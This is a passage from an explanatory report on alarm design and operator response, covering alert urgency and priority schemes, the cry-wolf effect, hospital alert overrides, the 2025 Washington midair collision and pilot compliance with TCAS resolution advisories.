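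Here x is the property that the experimenters varied, k is a constant, and n measures how strongly the property affects perceived urgency. For speed, n was about 1.35, so doubling the speed multiplied perceived urgency by about 2.5. For pitch, n was about 0.38, so doubling the pitch multiplied it by only about 1.3. Designers can therefore give the most dangerous conditions the most urgent sounds, a method called urgency mapping. Speed is the most effective property to change.

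These experiments measured people's judgements, but a sound that people judge urgent may not produce a better response. In a simulated driving experiment, Graham (1999) found that drivers reacted faster to sounds with an obvious everyday meaning than to conventional warnings, but they also braked more often when no collision was imminent. If a detector gives many false alarms, a very urgent sound could do more harm than a milder one.

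Flashing lights show a similar pattern. Chan and Ng (2009) found that people rated red flashing lights as the most hazardous, and that lights seemed more hazardous as they flashed faster, up to 240 flashes a minute, the most effective rate in the study. Text flashing that fast would be hard to read. The older aviation guidance that Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite recommends only 20 to 60 flashes a minute for text, with the text visible for 70% of each cycle, but allows 120 to 300 for a symbol.

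### Ranking alerts by urgency

The US rule on cockpit alerts covered only coloured lights when it took effect in 1977. The FAA first amended it in 2010, because newer cockpits combined lights with sounds, vibrations and messages. The amended rule divides alerts into three levels, according to how soon the crew must be aware of the condition and respond.

| Level | When the crew must be aware | When the crew must respond | Colour |
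|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

The two-sense requirement applies to warnings and cautions. Advisories cannot be green because green usually means that all is normal. The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow elsewhere in the cockpit, since pilots who see red all the time may stop treating it as a sign of danger. Weather radar is an accepted exception.

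When several alerts are due at once, the FAA wants time-critical warnings first, followed by other warnings, then cautions, then advisories. Only one should normally sound at a time. A new alert sounds after the current one finishes, but interrupts it if the delay would make the crew respond too late. The interrupted alert may then repeat if its cause is still present.

These levels are too coarse to settle every case. The European regulator gives a more detailed order in EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013), part of its standard for ground-proximity systems. It has 23 ranks, including these:

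| Rank | Alert | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft is in dangerous windshear, a sudden change in the wind | Warning |
| 2 | "Pull up", because the aircraft is sinking too fast near the ground | Warning |
| 5 | The aircraft has reached V1, the speed by which the crew must have decided whether to abandon take-off | Advisory |
| 6 | An engine has failed | Warning |
| 17 | "Sink rate", the milder form of rank 2 | Caution |
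| 23 | A milder windshear alert | Caution |

If an aircraft's descent steepens while a voice is calling "sink rate", "pull up" takes priority. The V1 speed callout outranks the engine-failure warning although it is only an advisory, probably because it is useful only at the moment the aircraft reaches that speed. EASA lists collision alerts separately and allows them to sound at the same time as ground-proximity callouts, so a crew could hear two voices at once.

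Engineers at process plants usually sort alarms into three or four priority classes, based on how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it. A common guideline puts about 5% of alarms in the highest of three classes, 15% in the middle and 80% in the lowest. At the imaginary company with 4,500 alarms per plant, that would be 225 high-priority alarms, 675 medium and 3,600 low. These percentages are a convention among practitioners and no experiment established them, but it makes sense to keep the top class small. If half of all alarms were high priority, the label would hardly help an operator choose between two of them.

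Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin propose four alert levels for air traffic control: immediate danger, risk of harm soon, information that may need action, and equipment faults. Such a ranking helps only if the operator can see or hear which level an alert has. The conflict alert in the Washington tower in 2025 looked the same at every severity.

### Stating a condition or commanding an action

A command such as "pull up" saves the operator from working out a response, but only if the words make the action clear.

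In an old version of the cockpit collision system, the spoken words of one resolution advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", did not make the manoeuvre clear. The pilot was supposed to slow the climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute, and had to read the figure from an instrument. *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead, which made the situation worse. This was the only resolution advisory with unclear wording, and it was also the most common, at up to two-thirds of the total.

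Engineers replaced it with "Level off, level off", which always means reducing vertical speed to zero. This simplified both the manoeuvre and the wording, so any improvement afterwards could come from either. With the new command, some aircraft level off hundreds of feet short of the altitude that air traffic control has cleared them to reach, but EUROCONTROL judged that this would not cause more conflicts with other aircraft.

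An operator also needs to know whether a command is binding. US towers have a runway safety system that calls "go around" when an aircraft is about to land on a runway the system classifies as unsafe. In one incident report that Ruskin and colleagues collected, a controller let a landing continue despite the alarm because the other aircraft had left the runway. The controller who filed the report had thought obeying the alarm was mandatory, but then learned that the rest of the crew thought it was optional.

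A command is suitable when the operator has only seconds to respond to a hazard and there is one correct response. When the right action depends on facts the system does not have, an alert that describes the condition is safer, because the operator can combine that information with what she knows.

### Showing how likely the hazard is

Unlike most alerts, a likelihood alarm shows how strong the evidence is, for example by using different signals for "possible" and "likely". A graded alarm has several levels that reflect how severe or close the hazard is.

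The weaker detector from the previous section shows what a likelihood alarm can achieve. Suppose it examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hazards. With one threshold at 2, it gives 275 alerts, of which 50 are real. Adding a second threshold at 3 splits the same alerts into two groups:

| Alert | Number given | Real hazards | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert | 275 | 50 | 18% |
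| "Possible" (evidence from 2 to 3) | 246 | 34 | 14% |
| "Likely" (evidence above 3) | 29 | 16 | 54% |

The operator now has good reason to stop other work for a "likely" alert. But two-thirds of the hazards the system detects are in the "possible" group, so an operator who learns to ignore that group will miss more hazards than if she checked every alert. The second threshold only helps her direct her limited attention to where it is most likely to matter, without adding new evidence.

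The experiments are encouraging but come from other settings. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite Gupta, Bisantz and Singh (2002), in which graded collision alerts helped drivers control their cars' sideways movement and skid less. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that likelihood alarms helped people divide their attention between two tasks and perform better. Neither finding shows how a controller would treat a "possible" alert after months of false alarms.

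One US air traffic system already uses likelihood to decide when to alert. If it is certain that two aircraft will come too close, it alerts the controller 20 minutes ahead. As the probability p falls, it waits longer, following a straight line:

minutes of notice = 10 + 10p

When a conflict has a 50% probability, the controller gets 15 minutes' warning. The delay gives doubtful conflicts time to resolve themselves, and even an unlikely one produces an alert 10 minutes ahead. The handbook suggests showing controllers the likelihood of the conflict, the reason for the alert, and the time left to act.

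### How much an alert can leave out

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether an AI assistant could save time by omitting from its explanations what the listener already knew. They recruited 114 people online to watch four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, with no colour or highlighting. In each of 20 scenes lasting about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical, and participants had to click on them.

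Before each scene, participants received a briefing on either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. For 56 people, a voice assistant then described each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, but only beeped when it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, the assistant used a model of what the listener knew to choose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. If the briefing had covered drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low".

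| Result | Full alerts | Tailored alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a 30% briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems caught after a 75% briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

The difference after the fuller briefing was small enough to be due to chance. Participants understood the shortened alerts. Their first click afterwards was correct 93% of the time, compared with an expected 29% for someone who knew only the words. Shortened alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average and full ones 2.8. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the problem after a shortened alert ended, but they still found it about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

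That comparison makes the short alerts look somewhat more effective than they were. The assistant tended to shorten alerts about problems that participants already expected, which should be easier to find. A click on any problem that matched the alert's wording also counted as a success. When an alert left three possibilities open, participants caught 73% of the individual problems it covered, compared with 97% of those that were fully described.

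Much of the overall gain probably came from choosing which problems to describe. The assistant with full alerts used its time on early problems, including many from the briefing, and described none of the 332 that arose late, while the tailored assistant gave alerts for 83% of them. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effects of selection, timing and wording. A useful next test would include an assistant that skips known problems but describes the rest in full.

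The tailored assistant also had an unrealistic advantage, because it had access to the exact contents of each briefing. A real system would have to infer what an operator had noticed and remembered, and an error could leave her with a "battery low" alert without knowing which drone it referred to. Tailored alerts did not give participants a more accurate picture of the scene afterwards, which would matter if they had to hand over to someone else. The experiment is good evidence that people can fill in gaps in an AI system's alerts under time pressure, but much weaker evidence for leaving the location out of an emergency warning.

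### Which advice controllers have tested

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin offer a procedure for designing alerts as well as advice on individual features. At least three controllers score an alert from 0 to 5 on 15 properties, such as how noticeable it is, who receives it and whether they can silence it. Interviews then focus on the most important properties, engineers build a prototype, and the controllers score it again.

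Controllers first tried the procedure on the existing conflict alert and agreed that it covered every important characteristic. A team from the controllers' union then helped design an alarm for microbursts, which are sudden, violent downdraughts. It combines a tone with the word "microburst", spoken twice. At a national meeting, 62 controllers who had not seen the prototype evaluated it, and their preferences matched the team's. This is useful evidence that controllers like the design, but it does not measure whether they would notice a microburst sooner. The evidence for the handbook's other advice varies:

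| Recommendation | Main support |
|---|---|
| Combine senses for the most urgent alerts | Controllers found such alerts more urgent, but also more annoying |
| Give each hazard its own sound | Laboratory studies, incident reports and interviews with three former controllers |
| Add speech to emergency alarms | Faster responses outside aviation |
| Use vibration | Simulated cockpits and other settings, but no use in air traffic control |
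| Show the likelihood of the hazard | Studies of driving and of people doing two tasks |
| Use four priority levels | The authors' judgement, drawing on research, incident reports and interviews |

### Rewriting a poor alert

Suppose the operator with the filling tank hears the same beep that accompanies every other alarm in the control room, and reads this:

> ALARM 0417 LT-203 PV HI 90.3

"LT-203" is the level gauge and "PV" is its reading. In the earlier timeline, she spent 80 seconds identifying the problem and checking that it was real. A better message would be:

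> TANK 3 LEVEL HIGH: 90%
> Overflows in 4 min 50 s. Close inlet valve.
> Second gauge: 90%. Inflow: 2% a minute.

The first line of the message follows the FAA's format for cockpit messages, which gives the general subject, the location and the nature of the problem. The second line gives the deadline and the action, and the third gives the evidence the operator would otherwise have to look up. A distinctive high-priority tone should accompany the message. She has minutes to act, so she can read the details and does not need them spoken.

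The command is safe only if closing the valve is right whenever this alarm sounds. If closing it could damage the pump, the engineers should tell her to stop the pump first, or state the condition and let her choose. The message should also show the second gauge's reading when the two gauges disagree. If the second gauge read 60%, she would have reason to suspect foam.

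## Why do operators stop responding to alarms?

Even a well-written alarm does little good if the operator has stopped paying attention to it. Suppose foam has set off the tank alarm 40 times this month, and each time the level was safe. The next time it sounds, the operator may finish her phone call before responding, or silence the alarm without looking at the second gauge.

Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Alert fatigue is a broader term for responding more slowly or less often after many alerts that needed no action, including alerts that were correct but useless. Laboratory experiments produce the effect fairly reliably. It is harder to find in working control rooms, partly because an operator who does nothing after an alarm may already have dealt with the problem.

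### How people treat an unreliable alarm

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the early experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. Fear only roughly predicts action, and later researchers measured what people did when an alarm sounded.

Getty and colleagues (1995) varied an alarm's predictive value (the share of alarms that are real) and timed people's responses. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were real, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. Many alerts in actual use have a predictive value below 25%. For example, only about 12% of the hospital stays that Epic's first sepsis model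 flagged involved sepsis.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people responded to alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. About 10% instead answered every alarm when 75% were real, or none when 25% were real.

Matching is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell which alarms are real. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real. An operator who ignores them all makes the right decision 75 times, and one who answers them all is right 25 times. An operator who matches by answering 25 at random will, on average, answer 6.25 real alarms and ignore 56.25 false ones, making 62.5 right decisions.

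This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If v is the predictive value, M the cost of missing a real hazard and F the cost of an unnecessary response, an operator with no other information should respond when:

v > F / (F + M)

If an overflow and an unnecessary valve closure are equally bad, the operator should respond if more than half of the alarms are real. If an overflow is 99 times as bad, she should respond if more than 1% are real. In either case she should respond to all of the alarms or to none, so matching her response rate to the share of alarms that are real is never the best choice.

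### False alarms and misses

One would expect false alarms to reduce an operator's compliance (acting on an alert) and misses to reduce reliance (trusting that nothing is wrong when the system is silent). Joachim Meyer proposed in 2004 that compliance and reliance are largely independent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this with 32 students who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Some had an aid prone to false alarms and others had one prone to misses. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, as Meyer's proposal predicts. But false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

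One possible reason is that false alarms are conspicuous. The operator hears every one, and may decide that the whole system is poor and watch the gauges herself. If so, lowering the alarm threshold to catch more hazards may bring less benefit, because the extra false alarms lead her to keep watching the gauges even when no alarm is sounding, which takes up her attention.

Evidence is divided on whether false alarms reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that they did, but their experiments were not designed to look for this effect. The experiments could also have hidden it, because the alarm that was wrong most often was also the one whose silence was most trustworthy.

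### Checking before acting

Operators can often check an alarm before deciding what to do, as the woman with the tank did when she looked at the second gauge. Manzey and colleagues studied the effect of this option in four experiments with a total of 256 students.

The students ran a simulated chemical plant. Containers of product arrived about six times a minute, and an alarm system showed a red light if the contents seemed faulty and a green one if they seemed fine. The students had five seconds to send each container back or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

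In every group, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, so the alarm's predictive value ranged from 10% to 90%. Students practised with feedback and then learned the alarm's exact record. They lost the same number of points for missing a faulty container as for sending back a good one.

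In the first experiment, students could not check the alarms. In the second, they could check them against data that were always accurate, but this took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. In the third, a check took about 14 seconds. The fourth returned to the quicker check but added another task, opening and closing valves in sequence to replace coolant. The table shows the most common response to a red light.

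| Predictive value | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Varied by person | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Varied by person | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Comply | Check | Check | Comply |
| 90% | Comply | Comply | Comply | Comply |

The cry-wolf effect was strong when students could not check the alarms. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 answered some of them, usually at a rate somewhat higher than the share of alarms that were real. The remaining three answered nearly all of them.

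The option to check almost eliminated the effect. Even when 90% of alarms were false, no student in the second experiment ignored nearly all of them. Oddly, students made better decisions with the worst alarms. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms with a predictive value of 10%, because they checked so many, but on only 82% of those with a predictive value of 70%, which they more often trusted. Checking also reduced output. In the groups with predictive values of 50% or less, students completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 when they could not check.

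Students were also more afraid of ignoring a real alarm than of answering a false one. When 90% of alarms were real, many complied without checking, accepting a 10% chance of being wrong. Ignoring an alarm carried the same risk when only 10% were real, but they checked. The points didn't justify this difference, though the story about running a chemical plant may explain it.

Making the check slower had little effect, but the extra task brought the cry-wolf effect back at the lowest predictive value, where three of 12 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. The extra task also made students comply more readily when the predictive value was 70%, which simply missing alarms would not explain. Busy students were therefore judging an alarm by its past accuracy instead of investigating it. This suggests that a plant with many false alarms could reduce the damage by making alarms easy to check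 and giving operators enough time to check them.

Students similarly trusted green lights less when more of them were wrong. In the second experiment, when the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share that students checked rose from almost none to about 40%. With the extra task, it rose to only about 9%. A busy operator may therefore keep relying on a system after seeing it miss hazards.

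The experiments are good evidence about how people choose between options, but weaker evidence about how operators behave over years in a control room. The students knew the alarm's exact record, and each session was short. Even in the group with the fewest faults, a faulty container arrived about every three minutes. An operator at a real plant may go years without a serious hazard, and her check of an alarm may be inconclusive.

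### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

An operator can reasonably ignore an alarm if it is very rarely real, missing a real one would do little harm, and she has more important work. She can also reasonably take no further action if she has already dealt with the problem. But if missing a real alarm could kill someone, even one that is usually false is worth quickly checking.

An operator's experience can mislead her about how often an alarm is real. If 1% of alarms are real, an operator who has seen 50 alarms has about a 60% chance of having seen only false ones. In that case, she cannot tell from experience whether the alarm is occasionally real or always false. Ignoring it may be understandable given what she knows, but still wrong given the stakes.

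*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes this problem for submarine crews who monitor cybersecurity alerts. Some alerts report faults that nobody can repair at sea, and others come with the installed system and never clear. A sailor may reasonably conclude that the display is noise and then overlook a real intrusion in the same list. The paper proposes a design and has no data on how crews behave.

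Operators can also fail to respond to an alarm without deciding to ignore it. They may be concentrating so hard on another task that they do not notice it, or they may hear it without taking in what it means. This can happen even with an excellent alarm. Fewer false alarms and easier checks help operators who have learned to dismiss an alarm, but overloaded operators need less work or a more noticeable signal. Many accidents probably involve both inattention and learned dismissal, and investigators cannot tell them apart from a log that shows only "no response".

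### Overrides in hospitals

When a doctor orders a medicine that may be dangerous, the hospital's software often shows an alert, which the doctor can override by dismissing it and going ahead. Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined three years of these alerts at a large US teaching hospital and found that clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate medicines.

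The researchers judged about 60% of these overrides to be appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Nearly all overrides of duplicate-medicine and allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with about 2% of overrides of alerts that suggested a different medicine because of a patient's kidney function. A hospital that knew only its overall override rate could not tell that it needed fewer alerts of the first two types and more attention to the third.

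Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) studied about 2,400 alert overrides in intensive care and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from medicines followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The overrides may not have caused all of this difference, because the patients in the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

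Unlike these doctors, the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment mostly obeyed false alarms. The students had little experience with medicines or the alerts. Experience may make doctors less likely to obey false alarms but quicker to dismiss real ones.

Bedside monitors, which sound when a reading such as heart rate leaves a set range, have an even worse record. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. Nurses may still check the patient after an invalid alarm, so this is not an override rate. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when the patient's monitor had given more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. This is some of the better evidence of alert fatigue in real work, although the nurses may also have been slower because they were busier or already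 knew that the patient was well.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also get many unnecessary conflict alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007) analysed 607 conflict alerts from five centres that handle aircraft en route and 17 facilities that handle them near airports. According to the NTSB's report on the 2025 Washington collision, the study estimated that 81% to 87% of all alerts were nuisance alerts and found that controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts near airports.

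The unanswered alerts led to no recorded errors. Many were so brief that the situation had resolved itself or the controller had already fixed it. When controllers acted, they had done so before the alert in 67% of cases. If that share also applies near airports, out of 100 alerts there, controllers did nothing about 44, had already acted on about 38, and acted only after the alert in about 18. Controllers could have learned something useful from the alert in roughly those 18 cases, which fits the estimate that more than 80% were nuisances.

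Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in live data on 495 conflict alerts from en-route air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they left more real alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came.

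These findings are compatible. Allendoerfer and colleagues showed that most alerts were of little use to controllers, and the NTSB cites the study when it warns that so many alerts may desensitise controllers. Wickens and colleagues tested whether this had happened and found that the alerts controllers ignored were ones that didn't need a response. The share of false alerts in their study is much lower than the share of unhelpful alerts in Allendoerfer's, probably because an alert about a real conflict that the controller has already resolved is a nuisance but not false.

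In Manzey's laboratory experiments, giving people an easy way to check alarms removed most of the cry-wolf effect. This helps explain why controllers coped so well, since they can check an alert against the radar display. But the evidence from en-route centres may not apply to airport towers, where aircraft fly much closer together and a controller may have only seconds to respond. The study also could not show how controllers would respond to an alert that was nearly always right, because even the best centre had many false alerts.

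### The 2025 Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The tower's conflict alert had been on for 26 seconds. The NTSB did not find that a controller ignored the alert because of too many earlier false alarms.

One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, which used separate radio frequencies. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for watching another aircraft and staying clear of it. The controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had probably identified the wrong aircraft among several lights in the distance.

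| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 120 | The controller approves visual separation |
| About 90 | The number of aircraft he is handling rises to 12 |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts while he is talking to another helicopter |
| About 20 | He asks the Army crew whether they have the airliner in sight; the airliner's crew hears "Traffic, Traffic" |
| 17 | He tells the Army crew to pass behind the airliner, but a microphone click in the helicopter blocks the instruction |
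| A few seconds later | The Army crew again reports an aircraft in sight, and he approves visual separation again |
| About 1 | The airliner's crew sees the helicopter |

The controller therefore responded about six seconds after the alert began. He recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan, so the alert may not have prompted him. Either way, he was quick compared with the expert tower controllers in a study the NTSB cites, who took an average of between 14 and 204 seconds to detect various abnormal events.

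FAA rules required the controller to issue a safety alert to both crews, giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend "immediately". Instead, he asked one crew a question and gave the other no warning. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision. It thought he chose the question because it took less mental effort when he was overloaded.

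The controller's question resembles the checks in Manzey's experiments, except that those checks always gave the right answer. The pilot who answered was probably looking at the wrong aircraft, but the answer reassured the controller. Such a check is useful only if it does not depend on the mistake that created the danger.

### How the alert's design mattered

Conflict alerts were common in the Washington tower. The alert was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the last 30 minutes, although one long alert could span several transmissions. Display recordings for the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Controllers told the NTSB that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the conflict.

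The system uses three independent algorithms, some of which predict where the aircraft are going while others use their current positions. Whichever one triggers the alert, the controller hears the same sound and sees the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft and the same entry in a list. He has to work out from other information whether the conflict is minor or a collision is seconds away.

The rest of the tower team did not make up for this. The assistant controller heard the alert while writing down what the helicopters were doing, a task the NTSB thought she should have put off. The supervisor did not remember the alert. He had been in the supervisor's position for more than two hours and was probably less attentive than usual. He seems more likely to have missed the alert through inattention than to have decided to dismiss it, though someone who hears such alerts constantly may also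 fail to remember one.

The NTSB concluded that showing controllers how severe a conflict is would reduce their mental effort and probably speed up their reactions to the most critical alerts. It recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts "more salient and meaningful" according to severity, then train controllers to use them. An FAA manager testified that available software could give alerts from each of the three algorithms a different colour or sound. That would be a modest improvement, because the type of algorithm only roughly indicates how serious a conflict is.

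This controller reacted within six seconds, so reacting faster could have gained him little. To help, a severity cue would have had to change what he did, by making it clear that there was no time to ask the pilot a question. That seems plausible, but no experiment has tested it in these circumstances.

The cockpit alerts helped the crews even less. The airliner's "Traffic, Traffic" alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision but did not say where the helicopter was, and the crew were trained not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. The airliner was too low for the system to issue a resolution advisory. In the NTSB's simulations, an alert based on satellite position data would have given the airliner's crew the helicopter's position 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have shown the airliner 48 seconds before the collision,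 but the pilots were probably not looking at the tablets and could not have heard them over the noise.

### What the NTSB blamed

The first probable cause the NTSB listed was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The board also blamed the FAA for failing to review the route and act on earlier warnings, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation. The other causes it listed include the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the airliner, and the Army's failure to ensure that pilots knew about altimeter errors, which led this crew to fly above the maximum height.

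The tower's workload was also a cause. The supervisor had enough staff to give the helicopters their own controller but kept the two jobs combined. The board linked the resulting workload to the team's poor awareness of the traffic and its failure to issue safety alerts. It listed the limits of the cockpit alerts as a contributing factor. The design of the tower's conflict alert led to a recommendation but was not listed as a cause or contributing factor.

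The route probably contributed to the number of alerts. Between January 2018 and February 2025, the NTSB counted 4,067 occasions when a helicopter on this route or a neighbouring one came within 1,000 feet of an airplane, and 348 when the distance was 500 feet or less. When aircraft routinely fly that close, a proximity alert will sound often, however well engineers tune it. Moving the route would reduce the danger and the number of alerts.

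### What has changed since

The FAA has done the most to change the routes and procedures. In March 2025 it permanently closed the section of the route beside the airport and ended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes within five miles of the airport, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. It later extended the ban on visual separation to most controlled airspace. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had found in its data a "structural reliance" on visual separation where it was not safe enough, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026).

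Progress on the alerts is slower. The FAA published its replies to the NTSB's recommendations in May 2026. The Air Current, an aviation news site, described many of the replies as vague. The FAA said it would update the standards for cockpit collision systems and might revise the heights at which they give alerts, but it did not commit to requiring airlines to install the newer system. The Air Current's account mentions no specific plan for the tower's conflict alert.

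In September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its DCA crash safety recommendations unacceptable. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports that the board publicly criticized the FAA mainly for not committing to require cockpit traffic displays with audible alerts.

Congress may force some progress on the conflict alert. A House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a task force to identify improvements to the alert. The House passed the bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10, but the Senate had already passed a different one, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. In late July, the NTSB was still urging the two chambers to agree on a single version, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

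## Do pilots follow urgent cockpit warnings?

The airliner at Washington was too low to get a resolution advisory, but crews at higher altitudes do get them. Researchers have better data on these advisories than on most other cockpit warnings because the aircraft's transponder reports each one to radar stations on the ground, so they can compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next.

In the busiest part of European airspace, pilots fully followed a little over half of the advisories. In most of the other cases, they changed their vertical speed in the right direction, but not by enough.

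### What the pilot has to do

When a voice calls "Climb, climb", the instruments show which vertical speeds are safe, and the pilot has to reach one of them, normally a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. The international standard assumes that the pilot starts within five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft up or down at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. From level flight this takes another 3.1 seconds, so a response that meets the standard is complete about eight seconds after the call. If the system then changes its instruction, it allows the pilot only 2.5 seconds to react, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, a page in an online aviation safety library. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre by hand, though some Airbus autopilots can do it for them.

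IATA, the airlines' trade association, also says crews must tell the controller at once if following the advisory means departing from their instructions, and must return to their assigned altitude after the system announces "Clear of conflict". If they get a climb advisory when they are about to land, they should abandon the landing.

*Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, emphasises that pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller. When both aircraft have the collision-avoidance system, it directs one to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite may therefore follow the other aircraft into the same airspace.

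### What the radar recorded

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who both worked at EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering about nine million flight hours, for *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, an article on the study's first edition, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) calculated that a resolution advisory (RA) occurred once every 6,567 flight hours, or about once every eight years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year.

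The 2022 report examines 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Of these, 144 told pilots only to avoid certain vertical speeds. The researchers could not assess them because the radar messages do not include those speeds. For the other 1,032, they first compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one at fixed times after the advisory (Method A).

| Aircraft's vertical speed (Method A) | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
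|---|---|---|---|
| As instructed ("followed") | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Too strong | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 706 |

The later columns include only advisories that lasted that long. Many pilots reached the required speed late, and a growing share overshot it. Overshooting can disrupt other traffic or create a conflict with a third aircraft.

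### Pilots who appeared to go the wrong way

The most alarming figure is the 34% in the opposite direction, but most of these pilots probably had not manoeuvred the wrong way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international associations of pilots and controllers, repeated the figure as the share that had.

Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when the system issues a "Level off" advisory. The pilot responds after five seconds, reducing the climb at 0.25g, or about 480 feet a minute every second. Three seconds into that response, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. Method A can count this as an opposite response because the advisory forbids any climb. But the pilot has done what the standard requires, and the aircraft will be level in another second and a half.

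After experts raised this problem, the researchers added Method B, which allows for the pilot's reaction time, the limit on acceleration, and errors in the radar data. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction.

| Response after 8 seconds (Method B) | All advisories | Level off | Climb or descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 55% | 63% | 31% |
| Right direction but too weak | 31% | 28% | 39% |
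| No detectable response | 9% | 4% | 23% |
| Opposite | 1% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Too strong | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,029 | 759 | 270 |

Of the 759 level-off advisories, only one led to a change in the wrong direction. This is encouraging for the "Level off" wording, which replaced an unclear command that some pilots had responded to by flying the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski want data from onboard recorders before deciding which method is better, but they suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses. Method B seems the fairer measure of what pilots did, though Method A still usefully shows how long the aircraft took to reach a safe vertical speed.

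### Climb and descend advisories

Advisories to climb or descend remain a concern under Method B. Pilots followed less than a third of them and made no detectable response to almost a quarter.

Four more seconds hardly helped the pilots who had not responded after eight. Of these 63 pilots, 41 still had the advisory at twelve seconds. Of those 41, 36 had still not responded, four had moved the wrong way and one had begun a weak response. Among pilots who were flying level when the advisory came, 24 of 38 made no detectable response, compared with 39 of the 232 who were already climbing or descending.

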